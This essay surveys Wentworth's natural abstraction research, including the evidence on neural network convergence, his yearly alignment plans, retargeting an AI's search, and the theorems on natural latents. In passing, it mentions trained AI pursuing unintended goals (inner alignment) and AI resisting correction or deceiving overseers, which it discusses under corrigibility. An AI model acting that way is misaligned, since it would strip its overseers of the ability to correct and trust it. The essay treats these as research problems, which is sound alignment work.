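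Wentworth defended his informal style by arguing that it is a mistake to add formal detail before finding the right formalism. He had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but he did experiments to find out what was true, not to persuade others. This is a reasonable way to explore an idea, but it left other people with little evidence for judging a hypothesis that he himself considered mainly empirical.

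His main disagreement was about the choice of variables. He thought that because physical influences are local, the universe itself provides a natural way to divide it into variables, and that no agent's senses would deliver five distant patches of space already mixed together. A physicist in the comments supported him with a parallel from quantum mechanics. Researchers there who look for information recorded redundantly in many places face the same choice, and several of them also use locality to make it. One of the reviewers remained doubtful because physicists often describe a large cloud of particles by its centre of mass, which depends on every particle.

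Other readers raised problems that locality doesn't solve. One asked how the hypothesis accounts for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on a bedroom floor make three things, but you can't learn this from any one of them, though "three" seems as natural as any concept. Another wanted more attention to learning, because a theory that all minds learn the same abstractions needs to cover which ones they can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation. This resembles Demski's 2019 complaint that Wentworth was studying agents without the process that produces them.

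### Whether trained networks converge

Other researchers have tested convergence by comparing neural networks, with mixed early results. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite work from 2014 in which separately trained image networks shared some features but not others. They also cite a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Even with the same design and the same order of training data, the networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order. The evidence from animal brains is also mixed. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, but only some mammals arrange these neurons in pinwheel patterns.

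In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence was that networks represent the same things more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even when one learned from pictures and another from text.

Researchers compare two such networks by giving one a set of pictures and the other the matching captions. Each network turns each item into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The two spaces have different dimensions, so researchers cannot compare positions directly. Instead, they check whether pictures that are close together in one space have captions that are close together in the other.

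Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. If the networks have 24 and 32 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores, which will be high partly by chance.

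To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the measurement many times to find what score two networks would get by chance. They then set any real score below roughly the top 5% of the chance scores to zero, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scored 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of networks, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items. Another finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each space and counts how many are the same. Two unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of these neighbours.

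| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with language ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The two overall measures were largely no longer related to model ability, but the measure of shared neighbours still was. Better language models were closer to vision models in which things they represented as alike, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video in place of pictures, although only the larger video models showed the trend. They propose that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" rather than on one overall model of reality.

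*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair, because the neighbour measure depends only on which items belong together, while the overall measures also depend on exact distances or similarities. The paper introduces an overall measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items in each network into one tree, using the shortest set of links, and counts how many links the trees of two networks share. After the same correction for chance, this agreement also generally rose with model size. The paper concludes that networks converge on relationships at both small and large scales, but much less on distances.

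The tree also measures local structure, though, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. The test of distances was also very strict. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight that fell as the two networks disagreed about its length. A difference of 1% cuts the weight to 0.37 at their middle setting and to practically zero at the strictest, where ordinary measurement error might be enough to fail the test. The test shows that networks don't share a precise geometry, but they may still have more in common than a list of neighbours.

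*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks converge as already overwhelming, but finds no agreement about what they are converging on, which is the important question for Wentworth's purposes. If two networks both represent an oak as more similar to a birch than to a bus, they may both have something like the concept of a tree. But they could share these similarities without dividing the world into the same discrete concepts, and they may still differ in the unusual cases that matter most for the pointers problem. None of these experiments measured information at a distance in the world and then looked for it in the networks, as Wentworth's plan required. They provide good evidence for part of the universality hypothesis, but hardly any for his mathematical account of it.

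### Choices that physics leaves open

The box of gas is the clearest example of a natural abstraction, because chaos seems to leave any observer with the same few quantities. But even describing the gas requires some choices that physics doesn't determine. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists count the arrangements of molecules that would look the same from outside. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the count is infinite until someone divides them into small cells, and classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells. Physicists can also define entropy without cells, but in an isolated gas that entropy never increases. The familiar increase appears only under a coarser description, which an observer with different instruments or interests could choose differently.

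This argument applies better to entropy than to Wentworth's own list. In a sealed and insulated box, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules don't depend on how anyone divides the positions into cells. Entropy does, though changing the size of the cells normally just adds a constant to the entropy of a given gas.

But no real box is perfectly insulated. The energy of a flask of hot gas is effectively constant over the next second, but by tomorrow the flask will have cooled to room temperature and its energy today will be irrelevant. Which quantities belong in the summary therefore depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. Similarly, the bit that flips 10% of the time is worth keeping for predictions one step away, but is almost no use twenty steps away. Minds that work at similar timescales might still learn the same concepts, but a mind that worked much faster or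 over much longer periods might need different ones.

Concepts from different scales don't always fit together, which is a problem for the idea of a single global ontology. For example, sunlight makes bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool where many rays meet. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness there, while wave optics predicts finite brightness with fine fringes. But physicists still use the pattern of rays to explain where the fringes appear. They need both descriptions, and neither is just a shorter version of the other.

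The evidence from neural networks can't settle whether different minds learn the same abstractions, because the networks in these experiments all learned from material that people made. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see. People photograph what interests them, and write about the same things in words that reflect human categories. Two networks that learn from such material could agree because both have found the structure of the world or because both have found the structure of human interests. Networks that learned from simulations of galaxies or from protein folding might form concepts with no everyday equivalent.

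If shared human data explain the agreement, AI systems may still learn human concepts, and researchers can still use this. But researchers would then be relying on how companies currently train AI, which could change, rather than on a fact about the world that every capable mind must discover.

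## The yearly research plans from 2021 to 2025

Every December from 2021 to 2025, Wentworth published an AI alignment plan that explained the purpose of his abstraction research. In *Abstraction 2020*, the stated purpose had been to develop a theory suitable for embedded agency. In the yearly plans, it is to align AI, and embedded agency is at most one of several reasons to study abstraction.

| December | Goal | Role of abstraction | Place of embedded agency |
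|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Understand agency, then build an AI that learns human values | Removes an obstacle to many questions about agents | Part of a wider confusion about what agents are |
| 2022 | Find out which goals an AI's own concepts can express | Lets people read those concepts | Expected to get easier with a theory of abstraction |
| 2023 | Find a good goal among an AI's concepts and point its planning at it | Removes an obstacle to several different strategies | One of three routes to alignment that need abstraction |
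| 2024 | As in 2023 | Needs a test in a working product | A brief mention of one unpublished result |
| 2025 | As in 2023 | Needs new mathematics | Named once, in a summary of the 2023 argument |

### Understanding agents before designing one

The main steps in *The Plan*, from December 2021, are to resolve basic confusions about agency and then attempt ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth gave the plan a better than even chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI) killed everyone. His median guess was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

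Wentworth used "confusion" to mean that nobody knew which questions to ask, which approximations to trust or which details to ignore. For example, nobody could say in general what it means for one agent to try to help another that has a completely different model of the world. Nor could anyone use a perfect scan of a person's brain and surroundings to calculate what that person wants, even with unlimited computing power. He thought trial and error wouldn't get far without such answers, just as improving the range of gliders would never get one to the moon.

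Abstraction came first because many of these questions depend on it. Asking what a bacterium wants, for example, first requires a way to say which part of the tray is the bacterium. The "thermometer" Wentworth had proposed that April therefore now had a larger purpose. He compared it to the arrival of thermometers in the study of heat, and hoped it would let people test experimentally whether a neural network has a concept of a tree, or whether "human" is a natural abstraction. He expected to have efficient algorithms to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and thought the field would have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years.

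The plan also criticises MIRI, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote the 2018 survey. In Wentworth's view, MIRI's researchers had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, and had treated the question of what agents are as secondary. One of his examples was "tiling" agents, which make copies of themselves. Someone who wanted to understand agents in general would start a theory of evolution from them, studying perfect copying first, then adding mutations and checking the results against real organisms. MIRI had instead studied formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. This is a strange way to study evolution, but it makes sense for an AI that has to keep its guarantees when it rewrites itself.

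In 2019 Wentworth had described this as a difference between two legitimate goals. By 2021 he thought his own goal was also the better one for alignment. He argued that a general theory would be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning supply evidence for it, and that it would apply to more kinds of AI. He added that people at MIRI differed widely, that they seemed to have moved in his direction since *Embedded Agency*, and that MIRI was still the best organization at this kind of work.

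The criticism fits MIRI's proofs about self-modification better than work on embedded world-models. Demski and Garrabrant had asked how any reasoner smaller than its world should form beliefs, which is already a general question. Real organisms provide only limited evidence about it. If a bacterium finds sugar, its beliefs (if it has any) are good enough for that task, but they may not be what a limited reasoner ought to believe.

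### Definitions that hold up under pressure

Wentworth wrote *Why Agent Foundations?* (March 2022) for newcomers who wondered why some alignment researchers worked on what sounded like "weird pseudophilosophical" puzzles. His list of questions includes how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. He lists "how does abstraction work?" separately, as a question of his own.

He answered that alignment needs mathematical definitions that still capture what people mean by a concept when something optimizes hard for them. He called these definitions True Names. In his favourite example, engineers build a device whose radio noise has zero correlation with the signals inside it. An eavesdropper might still learn something about the signals by applying more complicated statistics to the noise. If the noise has zero mutual information with the signals, the eavesdropper can't learn anything about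 them from it by any method.

For example, suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 volt, equally often, and the strength of the noise is the square of the voltage. The correlation between signal and noise is zero because the positive and negative voltages cancel out. But an eavesdropper can tell whether the signal is 0 by listening for noise, which on average reveals 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits.

One reader objected that keeping secrets from an eavesdropper is like containing an AI that is already hostile, whereas alignment aims to build one that wants to stay on course. The example does show that some informal ideas have definitions this strong. It gives less reason to expect such a definition for human values, which people understand much less well than secrecy.

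Such a definition doesn't have to be exact, as Wentworth explained in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Suppose an AI maximizes a score û that differs from the true utility u by at most ε for every possible plan. Let p be the plan with the highest score and p* the plan that is really best. Then

$$u(p)\ge\hat u(p)-\epsilon\ge\hat u(p^*)-\epsilon\ge u(p^*)-2\epsilon$$

If every plan's score is within 1 point of its true value, the plan the AI chooses is at most 2 points worse than the best one. Wentworth concluded that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. A Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it makes will produce tiny, useless ones, because the number stops measuring usefulness at all once the factory changes its methods.

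The proof requires the score to be nearly right for every plan, including plans that no person has thought of. Demski could accept the proof and still doubt that anyone will find such a score, so it doesn't necessarily contradict his reading of the law, that approximate values are almost never good enough to optimize.

### Retargeting the search

Defining a goal well is of little use unless developers can make an AI pursue it. In August 2022, Wentworth proposed a way to do this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks represent and compute internally. Many alignment proposals were elaborate training schemes that good interpretability tools would improve. Wentworth argued that with good enough tools, developers could drop these schemes and "Just Retarget the Search".

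In this method, developers find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to aim at that concept. In the garden example, they would look for the part of the AI's model that corresponds to the tree's health and make the AI plan for that instead of rewarding it for green leaves.

This method works only if the AI has a suitable concept, which requires some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards different goals. If both conditions hold, it removes the problem of inner alignment, which is that a trained AI may pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. The developers still have to choose the right goal, which is the problem of outer alignment.

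Wentworth did not think retargeting was safe enough for a superintelligent AI, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He also expected developers to have to repeat the procedure throughout training, and probably to have to write the goal in the AI's internal language rather than find it ready-made. The AI would also need to handle ontological crises, or changes in its own ontology, well, because otherwise the goal might not last.

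In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a critic doubted that advanced AI would work this way. The critic argued that an AI that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its intelligence lies in how it comes up with those plans, and changing how it chooses among them may not change much.

Wentworth replied that a search can produce its own shortcuts. For example, a search for a way through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which paths to try first. This shortcut depends on the environment but not on the goal, so it would still work if the search were retargeted to a different destination.

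The critic then asked whether a human could be retargeted. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, though the result would be very different from a normal person. As evidence that people can plan for almost any task they are given, he pointed to a colleague who had recently built a prototype office, shipped books abroad by Christmas and settled complaints from neighbours. In an AI, he would change only the "outermost" search and leave it free to set its own smaller goals. The critic accepted that an AI could be built this way but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

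Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as an example of such specialization. Stockfish combines a search with many rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run but the rules would be useless. Wentworth answered that specialized systems like this won't be the dangerous ones. That is reasonable for chess programs, but a general AI could also be much better at some goals than others, and might then pursue human values less effectively than the goals its training prepared it for.

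### What replaced value learning

In December 2022 Wentworth reported that value learning was no longer his first target for advanced AI, though it remained his long-term target. The change began with corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't deceive them about its mistakes. He had mostly ignored corrigibility because researchers' lists of requirements looked like a collection of tricks, and because MIRI had found it incompatible with maximizing expected utility. He had also assumed that an AI with the right values would be corrigible to some extent, since people want that.

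Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, reversed this last argument. If people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to specify human values must also solve the mathematical problems of corrigibility. He had also argued that corrigibility might be a natural concept, because an AI that builds another AI and knows it may make mistakes would have its own reasons to want the new one to accept correction. A reader found this circular, because AIs would build corrigible successors only if corrigibility were already a natural solution to their problem.

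Wentworth was not convinced either way, so he stopped assuming that the goal should be human values and left the choice open. He considered the question largely empirical. Developers would have to find out whether an AI's internal concepts could naturally express human values, corrigibility, doing what the user means or imitating people, and choose among the goals that they could.

The new target did not change his daily work, because he thought all of the targets would require a theory of abstraction. This is a strength if he is right about what alignment requires, but it meant that the target gave him little guidance about what the theory should look like.

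Wentworth was otherwise optimistic. He thought Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, had reached roughly the same problem of abstraction from different directions, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would work primarily on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He reported that most other problems in the theory of agents became much easier with a decent mathematical account of abstraction.

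Wentworth did not have the algorithms he had hoped to demonstrate by the middle of the year. An attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, basically failed, but a more limited experiment on a small image network worked quite well. Wentworth noted that when theory moves faster than expected and practice moves slower, the theory may be losing touch with reality, but he was not yet worried.

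### An obstacle on many routes

The 2023 plan explains why Wentworth kept working on abstraction when his targets changed. He treats a plan as a prediction of one path events might take, and looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that would block progress on many possible paths. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work. But almost any design would have required quick prototypes and a way to see the electric fields inside them, so both were worth working on. Wentworth argues that abstraction is a robust bottleneck in alignment, and follows three routes to show how.

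The interpretability route leads to retargeting the search. Developers need to know which parts of a network represent concepts, but researchers had usually picked units that were easy to measure, such as single neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks the researchers have chosen the wrong units, while some people conclude that networks are too complicated to divide neatly.

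He compares this to an office where one team is building a pile of rocks and another is testing widgets. The manager assumes the teams need to consult each other only about office space. A widget tester proposes to pay someone to remove all the rocks and to install a machine that shakes the whole building. Neither idea affects office space, so the manager approves both. The work does not divide where the manager wanted it to, and the teams would have to study it to find a better division.

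Wentworth points to biology as evidence that such divisions exist. The networks of proteins that switch genes on and off have patterns that people can understand, although one might expect a random tangle because mutations can connect almost any of these proteins. This is encouraging, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because if researchers fail to find natural units in a network, he can always reply that they looked for the wrong ones.

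The first of the three problems in the embedded agency route is tiling agents. Wentworth wants a procedure that takes a detailed simulation of physics and determines whether anything in it reliably copies itself, and where. A bacterium should count even though its copies differ from it by many atoms. He guesses that 80% of this problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another, which is a question about abstraction. He also counts the second problem, the pointers problem, as a question about abstraction.

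The third problem is ontological crises. Wentworth calls this example "kind of a cheap shot", since it is obviously about ontology. He suggests that natural abstractions should stay the same when someone's understanding of the underlying physics changes. This would help someone who still wants a warm house after learning quantum mechanics. It would help less when high-level concepts change too, such as when someone stops believing in ghosts.

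These are real problems about embedded agents, but Wentworth chose them to show that abstraction matters. The plan doesn't discuss how an agent should reason when every hypothesis it can hold is false, or when it can't work out what its own beliefs imply. Those problems were central to the 2018 account of world-models, and it is less obvious that a theory of shared concepts would solve them.

The metaphilosophy route is for people who think alignment depends on better ways to do philosophy. If someone believes they love something that makes them miserable, they may reward an AI for providing it, and more practice will only make the AI better at providing it. To avoid this, people need to understand what they want, and Wentworth thinks moral philosophy has a very poor record of helping them. He estimates that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts,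 which a theory of abstraction could help with. But even a perfect definition of harm would not settle whether to harm one person to help five.

### A theorem to connect minds and their environments

Wentworth hoped that two lines of research would together produce a "grand theorem". One studies which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, and the other studies which structures tend to form inside a brain or a network as evolution or training shapes it. The theorem would show that certain internal structures tend to match the natural abstractions in the environment.

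For example, it might identify something in the human brain and in a neural network that tracks the same pattern in a forest. Researchers could then translate the network's concept of a tree into the human one by linking both to the trees themselves. They would also know why the translation should keep working in new situations. This would provide most of what retargeting the search requires, if the AI does have a general-purpose search.

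The theorem would also provide a new version of the abstraction thermometer, which Wentworth calls a "pragmascope". Researchers would train a network on some environment, find the internal structures the theorem picks out, and translate them into a form people can read. The result would show what counts as a "thing" for a wide range of minds. Someone studying tiling agents could then ask which parts of a simulation those minds would see as copies of one another, and check the answer inside trained networks.

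In 2019, the planned next step after ordinary maps was maps that contain themselves, but by 2023 it was a theorem about trained minds. In this plan, embedded tiling agents, corrigibility and a theory of what words mean are among the subjects to take up after that theorem.

Day to day, he and Lorell tested ideas on simple physical cases that were small versions of an ontological crisis. They imagined simulating a solid object as a set of connected particles, and then as a grid of cells that are switched on wherever the object is. No particle in the first simulation corresponds to a fixed cell in the second, but a good theory should make it possible to identify the same object in both.

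### Trying to build a product

By the end of 2023 Wentworth and Lorell had a new mathematical tool, natural latents, which handled approximation much better than the earlier theorems. To test it in practice, they decided to build a product that people would use, an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head without disturbing the rest of the picture. Otherwise, the edits will feel wrong and users will complain.

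They spent three to four months on the editor, always trying the easiest method first. They expected to learn something even if it failed. It did not work very well, and they learned little. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake" in December 2024. When a reader asked about the successful image experiment of 2022, he said the results had been about equally good both times. The earlier test had only required some natural-looking change, while an editor has to make the particular change the user wants.

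The project was a rushed attempt to apply the theory to one network, so its failure doesn't refute the theory. But it was the most direct test so far of whether natural latents match human concepts, and it produced no evidence that they do. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable. That work aimed to find good summaries of a flow automatically, so that a simulation would not have to follow every detail.

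Wentworth also defended working with image networks when most interpretability researchers studied language models. He argued that words are already abstractions made by people, so a network that learns from text is far removed from the physical world. Other researchers disagreed. One thought the general rules of how networks learn should be the same for both kinds of network, and another thought text is simpler to study because people have already done much of the abstraction. Wentworth's choice makes sense for his question of how concepts arise from physical detail, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what an existing language model is doing.

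By then, Wentworth's estimated odds of success had fallen below 50%. He had largely given up hope that the rest of the field would soon agree on its main questions and methods, and expected that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. They estimated that they would need to be three or four times more productive to be on track. Embedded agency appeared only in a list of the year's results, which included an unpublished version of the second law of thermodynamics for embedded agents.

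A month later, Wentworth tried to define the alignment problem. He argued that a goal makes sense only if the world contains certain patterns. A farmer may want a new hen to be third in the pecking order, but if the first hen pecks the second, the second pecks the third and the third pecks the first, there is no pecking order. Similarly, one can ask whether an AI shares human values only if the AI has something like a goal and people have something like values. He proposed that a system has a goal if the shortest good description of it treats it as choosing its actions to bring about some consistent result. By this definition, a thermostat that switches a heater on and off to keep a room at one temperature has a goal.

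The definition did not change the plan, but it shows that the missing Cartesian boundary had become a problem for someone observing an agent from outside. In 2018 it was a problem for the agent itself, which has to reason about a world that it is part of. Now someone who describes a thermostat in this way has to decide where the thermostat ends and the room begins. Wentworth lists this as an open question, and thinks it is probably a special case of how people pick out any object from its surroundings.

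### Starting from the world or from the mind

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps the goal of retargeting the search but reports a change of focus. Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. In 2025 they still published on the subject, including a paper that gives conditions for translating latent variables between two agents (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). But they were mainly looking for the next piece of mathematics, and did not know what it would be. The plan divides this search for new mathematics into two lines of work.

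The "territory-first" line looks for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suitable for any observer. Its standard example is again the box of gas. The Telephone Theorem and natural latents both belong here. They help to determine which information a summary should contain, but leave four main questions:

- **Diagrams.** Engineers and scientists often draw a system as boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram. Is this form general enough for every natural abstraction, and if so, why?
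- **Representation.** Once it is clear what information a summary should hold, what is the natural way to write it down?
- **Laws.** Natural latents might show that a law about a gas should involve its energy and volume. They don't show that doubling the energy of a simple gas at a fixed volume doubles its pressure.
- **Filling in detail.** Given the summary, how can one generate a realistic small patch of the system? The patch has to fit its surroundings, and nobody knows how to generate those realistically either.

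In the "mind-first" line, researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of the physical world and look for what the networks have in common. Ideally, they would discover how networks represent patterns in general before knowing what the patterns are. They could then read the natural abstractions of the real world out of the networks.

This line of research is much less developed. Wentworth thought it would probably need singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about learning in models where many different settings produce the same behaviour. He also mentioned diagrams in which two routes lead to the same result. For example, one can simulate every molecule of a gas for a minute and then measure its pressure, or measure the gas first and use the gas laws to predict its pressure a minute later. With a good abstraction, the two answers agree. None of this yet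 explains how the structure of an environment gets into a network.

A reader disputed the choice of singular learning theory because its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network at once, while real networks improve by small steps from their current setting. Suppose finding n parts of a solution together takes about e^(n/10) steps (the 10 is invented). A solution with 1,000 parts would take about 3 × 10⁴³ steps if the parts only work all together, but about 3,000 if the network can learn it in twenty useful pieces of 50 parts each. Whether a network learns a concept may therefore depend on how easily it can reach the concept in small steps, as well as on how well the concept fits the world.

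Another reader had a simpler explanation, that people draw diagrams of boxes and lines because they can't keep track of many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would have too many arrows to understand. This suggests that such diagrams reflect the limits of minds rather than the structure of the world. If so, part of the territory-first line of research would return to Wentworth's 2019 question about what a small agent's map should contain.

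### Whether the plan could work

Even if an AI learns natural abstractions, these may not include the concepts that matter most for alignment. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that uses them. Love and humour, for example, may be much more natural concepts for people than for an AI. How people's values would change as they learned more and reflected may also depend on how human minds work. Developers might then have to aim the AI at something like "what people would want after careful reflection", which is not a simple concept that an AI would learn by itself.

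An AI could still learn about love by studying the people in its environment, but it would be learning to predict what people call love, which may not tell it what they would count as love in situations unlike those in its training. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (February 2024) raises a related worry about retargeting. The AI may have concepts that correspond to what people care about, but these could be very fuzzy.

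In a 2022 discussion of fuzziness with a reader, Wentworth had said that words refer to clusters of similar things, so an odd case at the edge of a cluster doesn't prevent the concept from being natural. The reader answered that most of the danger may be at the edges. An AI can have a good concept of a tree while nobody knows whether it counts a palm as one. That uncertainty rarely matters in conversations about trees, but it could matter a great deal if the concept is "harm" and an AI is looking for plans that avoid it.

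The reader who doubted the value concepts also thought Wentworth and Lorell had generalized from too few examples. *Natural Latents* uses the same idea for the average energy of a gas, which its states at different times share, and for the general properties of dogs, which many individual dogs share. The reader thought particular objects and kinds of object were too different to treat together so early, and preferred to study many particular words in detail first and build up to a general theory slowly. Another reader compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate things.

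Good theories often connect things that look unrelated, so a theory can reasonably cover both gases and dogs. Newton's covered falling apples and the moon, and people could check its predictions about both. The failed image editor was an attempt to get that kind of evidence for natural latents, and nothing in the 2025 plan replaces it.

The same reader who made the comparison with economies thought that retargeting an AI to human values made no sense, because a mind's values are spread throughout its habits, its principles and its sense of what things are for. The reader imagined someone who will spend fifty years on a desert island with plenty of supplies, and asked what small change to their brain would make them devote much of that time to one unsolved problem in number theory. The person would eventually wonder why they were still working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions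 would also remove the ability they need to decide which smaller problems are worth solving along the way.

Another commenter replied that people can already plan for goals they don't have. They can ask what they would do if they wanted something quite different, and their answer is often nearly as good as the plans they make for themselves. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so their planning has to switch goals all the time. If a change to the brain could start this kind of planning for a new goal and keep it going, it would redirect a great deal of intelligence.

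The first reader agreed that this might work for ten minutes but still doubted that it could work for fifty years, though a few hours of thought had made them somewhat more optimistic. Ten minutes of planning shows that a mind can temporarily separate its planning from its own goals, but retargeting requires that separation to last as the AI learns new things and revises the concepts developers used to specify its goal.

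## Natural latents and the conditions for translating concepts, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell arrived at a new definition of a natural abstraction, the natural latent. The Telephone Theorem had covered only information that survives over infinite distances, but *Natural Latents*, the post that introduced the definition, also covers summaries that are slightly imperfect.

The September 2025 paper *Natural Latents* considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who might be a person and an AI. Each has learned a model of the same environment. Their models make identical predictions about some observable variables but may use different latent variables to explain those observables. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, models with completely different internal structures can make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function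 of Bob's, whatever latents he uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate hers.

### A shared bit and a noisy copy

The answer depends on two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observables, such as the states of two distant patches of the world, and let Λ be a latent. Mediation means that the observables are independent once one knows Λ:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$$

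Redundancy means that either observable alone determines Λ:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent satisfies both.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of two random bits, one shared and one private. The shared bit is a natural latent because one can read it from either observable and the private bits are independent of each other.

Suppose X₁ is a random bit and X₂ is a copy of it with a 10% chance of error. X₁ is a mediator, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. But it isn't redundant, because someone who sees only X₂ still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. A constant latent is redundant, since anyone can work out its value, but it isn't a mediator, because it leaves unexplained all 0.53 bits of information that X₁ and X₂ share.

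These numbers are the errors in the approximate version of the conditions, which requires

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{med}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_j)\le\epsilon_{red}\ \text{ for each } j$$

Here I is the information the observables still give about each other once Λ is known, and H is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable. Setting both errors to zero recovers the exact conditions.

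### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The paper's main theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Suppose it didn't, so that for some value of Λ, Λ′ could be either red or blue. Each observable reveals the colour, so X₁ and X₂ must always agree. But they are independent given Λ, so sometimes X₁ would indicate red while X₂ indicated blue, which is a contradiction.

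In the approximate case, the errors add up:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)\le\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of how the variables depend on each other, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If a system has two natural latents, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how they label the same values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

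Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why minds will often end up using natural latents. A mind with little room for information should favour the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single input should favour information it can recover from several. This is a plausible argument for the universality hypothesis, but the theorem is only about what one agent's latents determine, and it doesn't show that any mind will learn a natural latent.

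### Why only natural latents guarantee translation

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob might use, so she has her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if her latent is a mediator, she has the guarantee only if the latent is natural.

In the proof, Bob can use one of the observables as his latent. X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, nothing can reveal more about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

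Alice's latent has to be a mediator because otherwise it could be a constant. A constant is a function of any variable, so Alice could always translate it, but it would tell Bob nothing.

### Coins, gases and slow changes

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coin example. Carol starts out considering every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes each batch's median, which is the side that came up more often. The coin's bias exactly mediates between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch will almost always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

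The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the redundancy conditions has any error, and counting that error once tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, though, because it is a poor mediator. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time will almost always have the same median, but either batch of flips is enough to tell them apart easily. The table shows what happens if Carol summarizes the first batch more precisely. The paper gives only the 0.058 figure, but the others follow from the same model.

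| Summary of the first batch | Uncertainty about it after seeing the second batch (bits) | Shared information left unexplained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 |
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, to the nearest 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

A more precise summary explains more of what the batches have in common, but it also has more borderline cases in which the batches give different results. The best compromise is an imperfect one at an intermediate level of precision.

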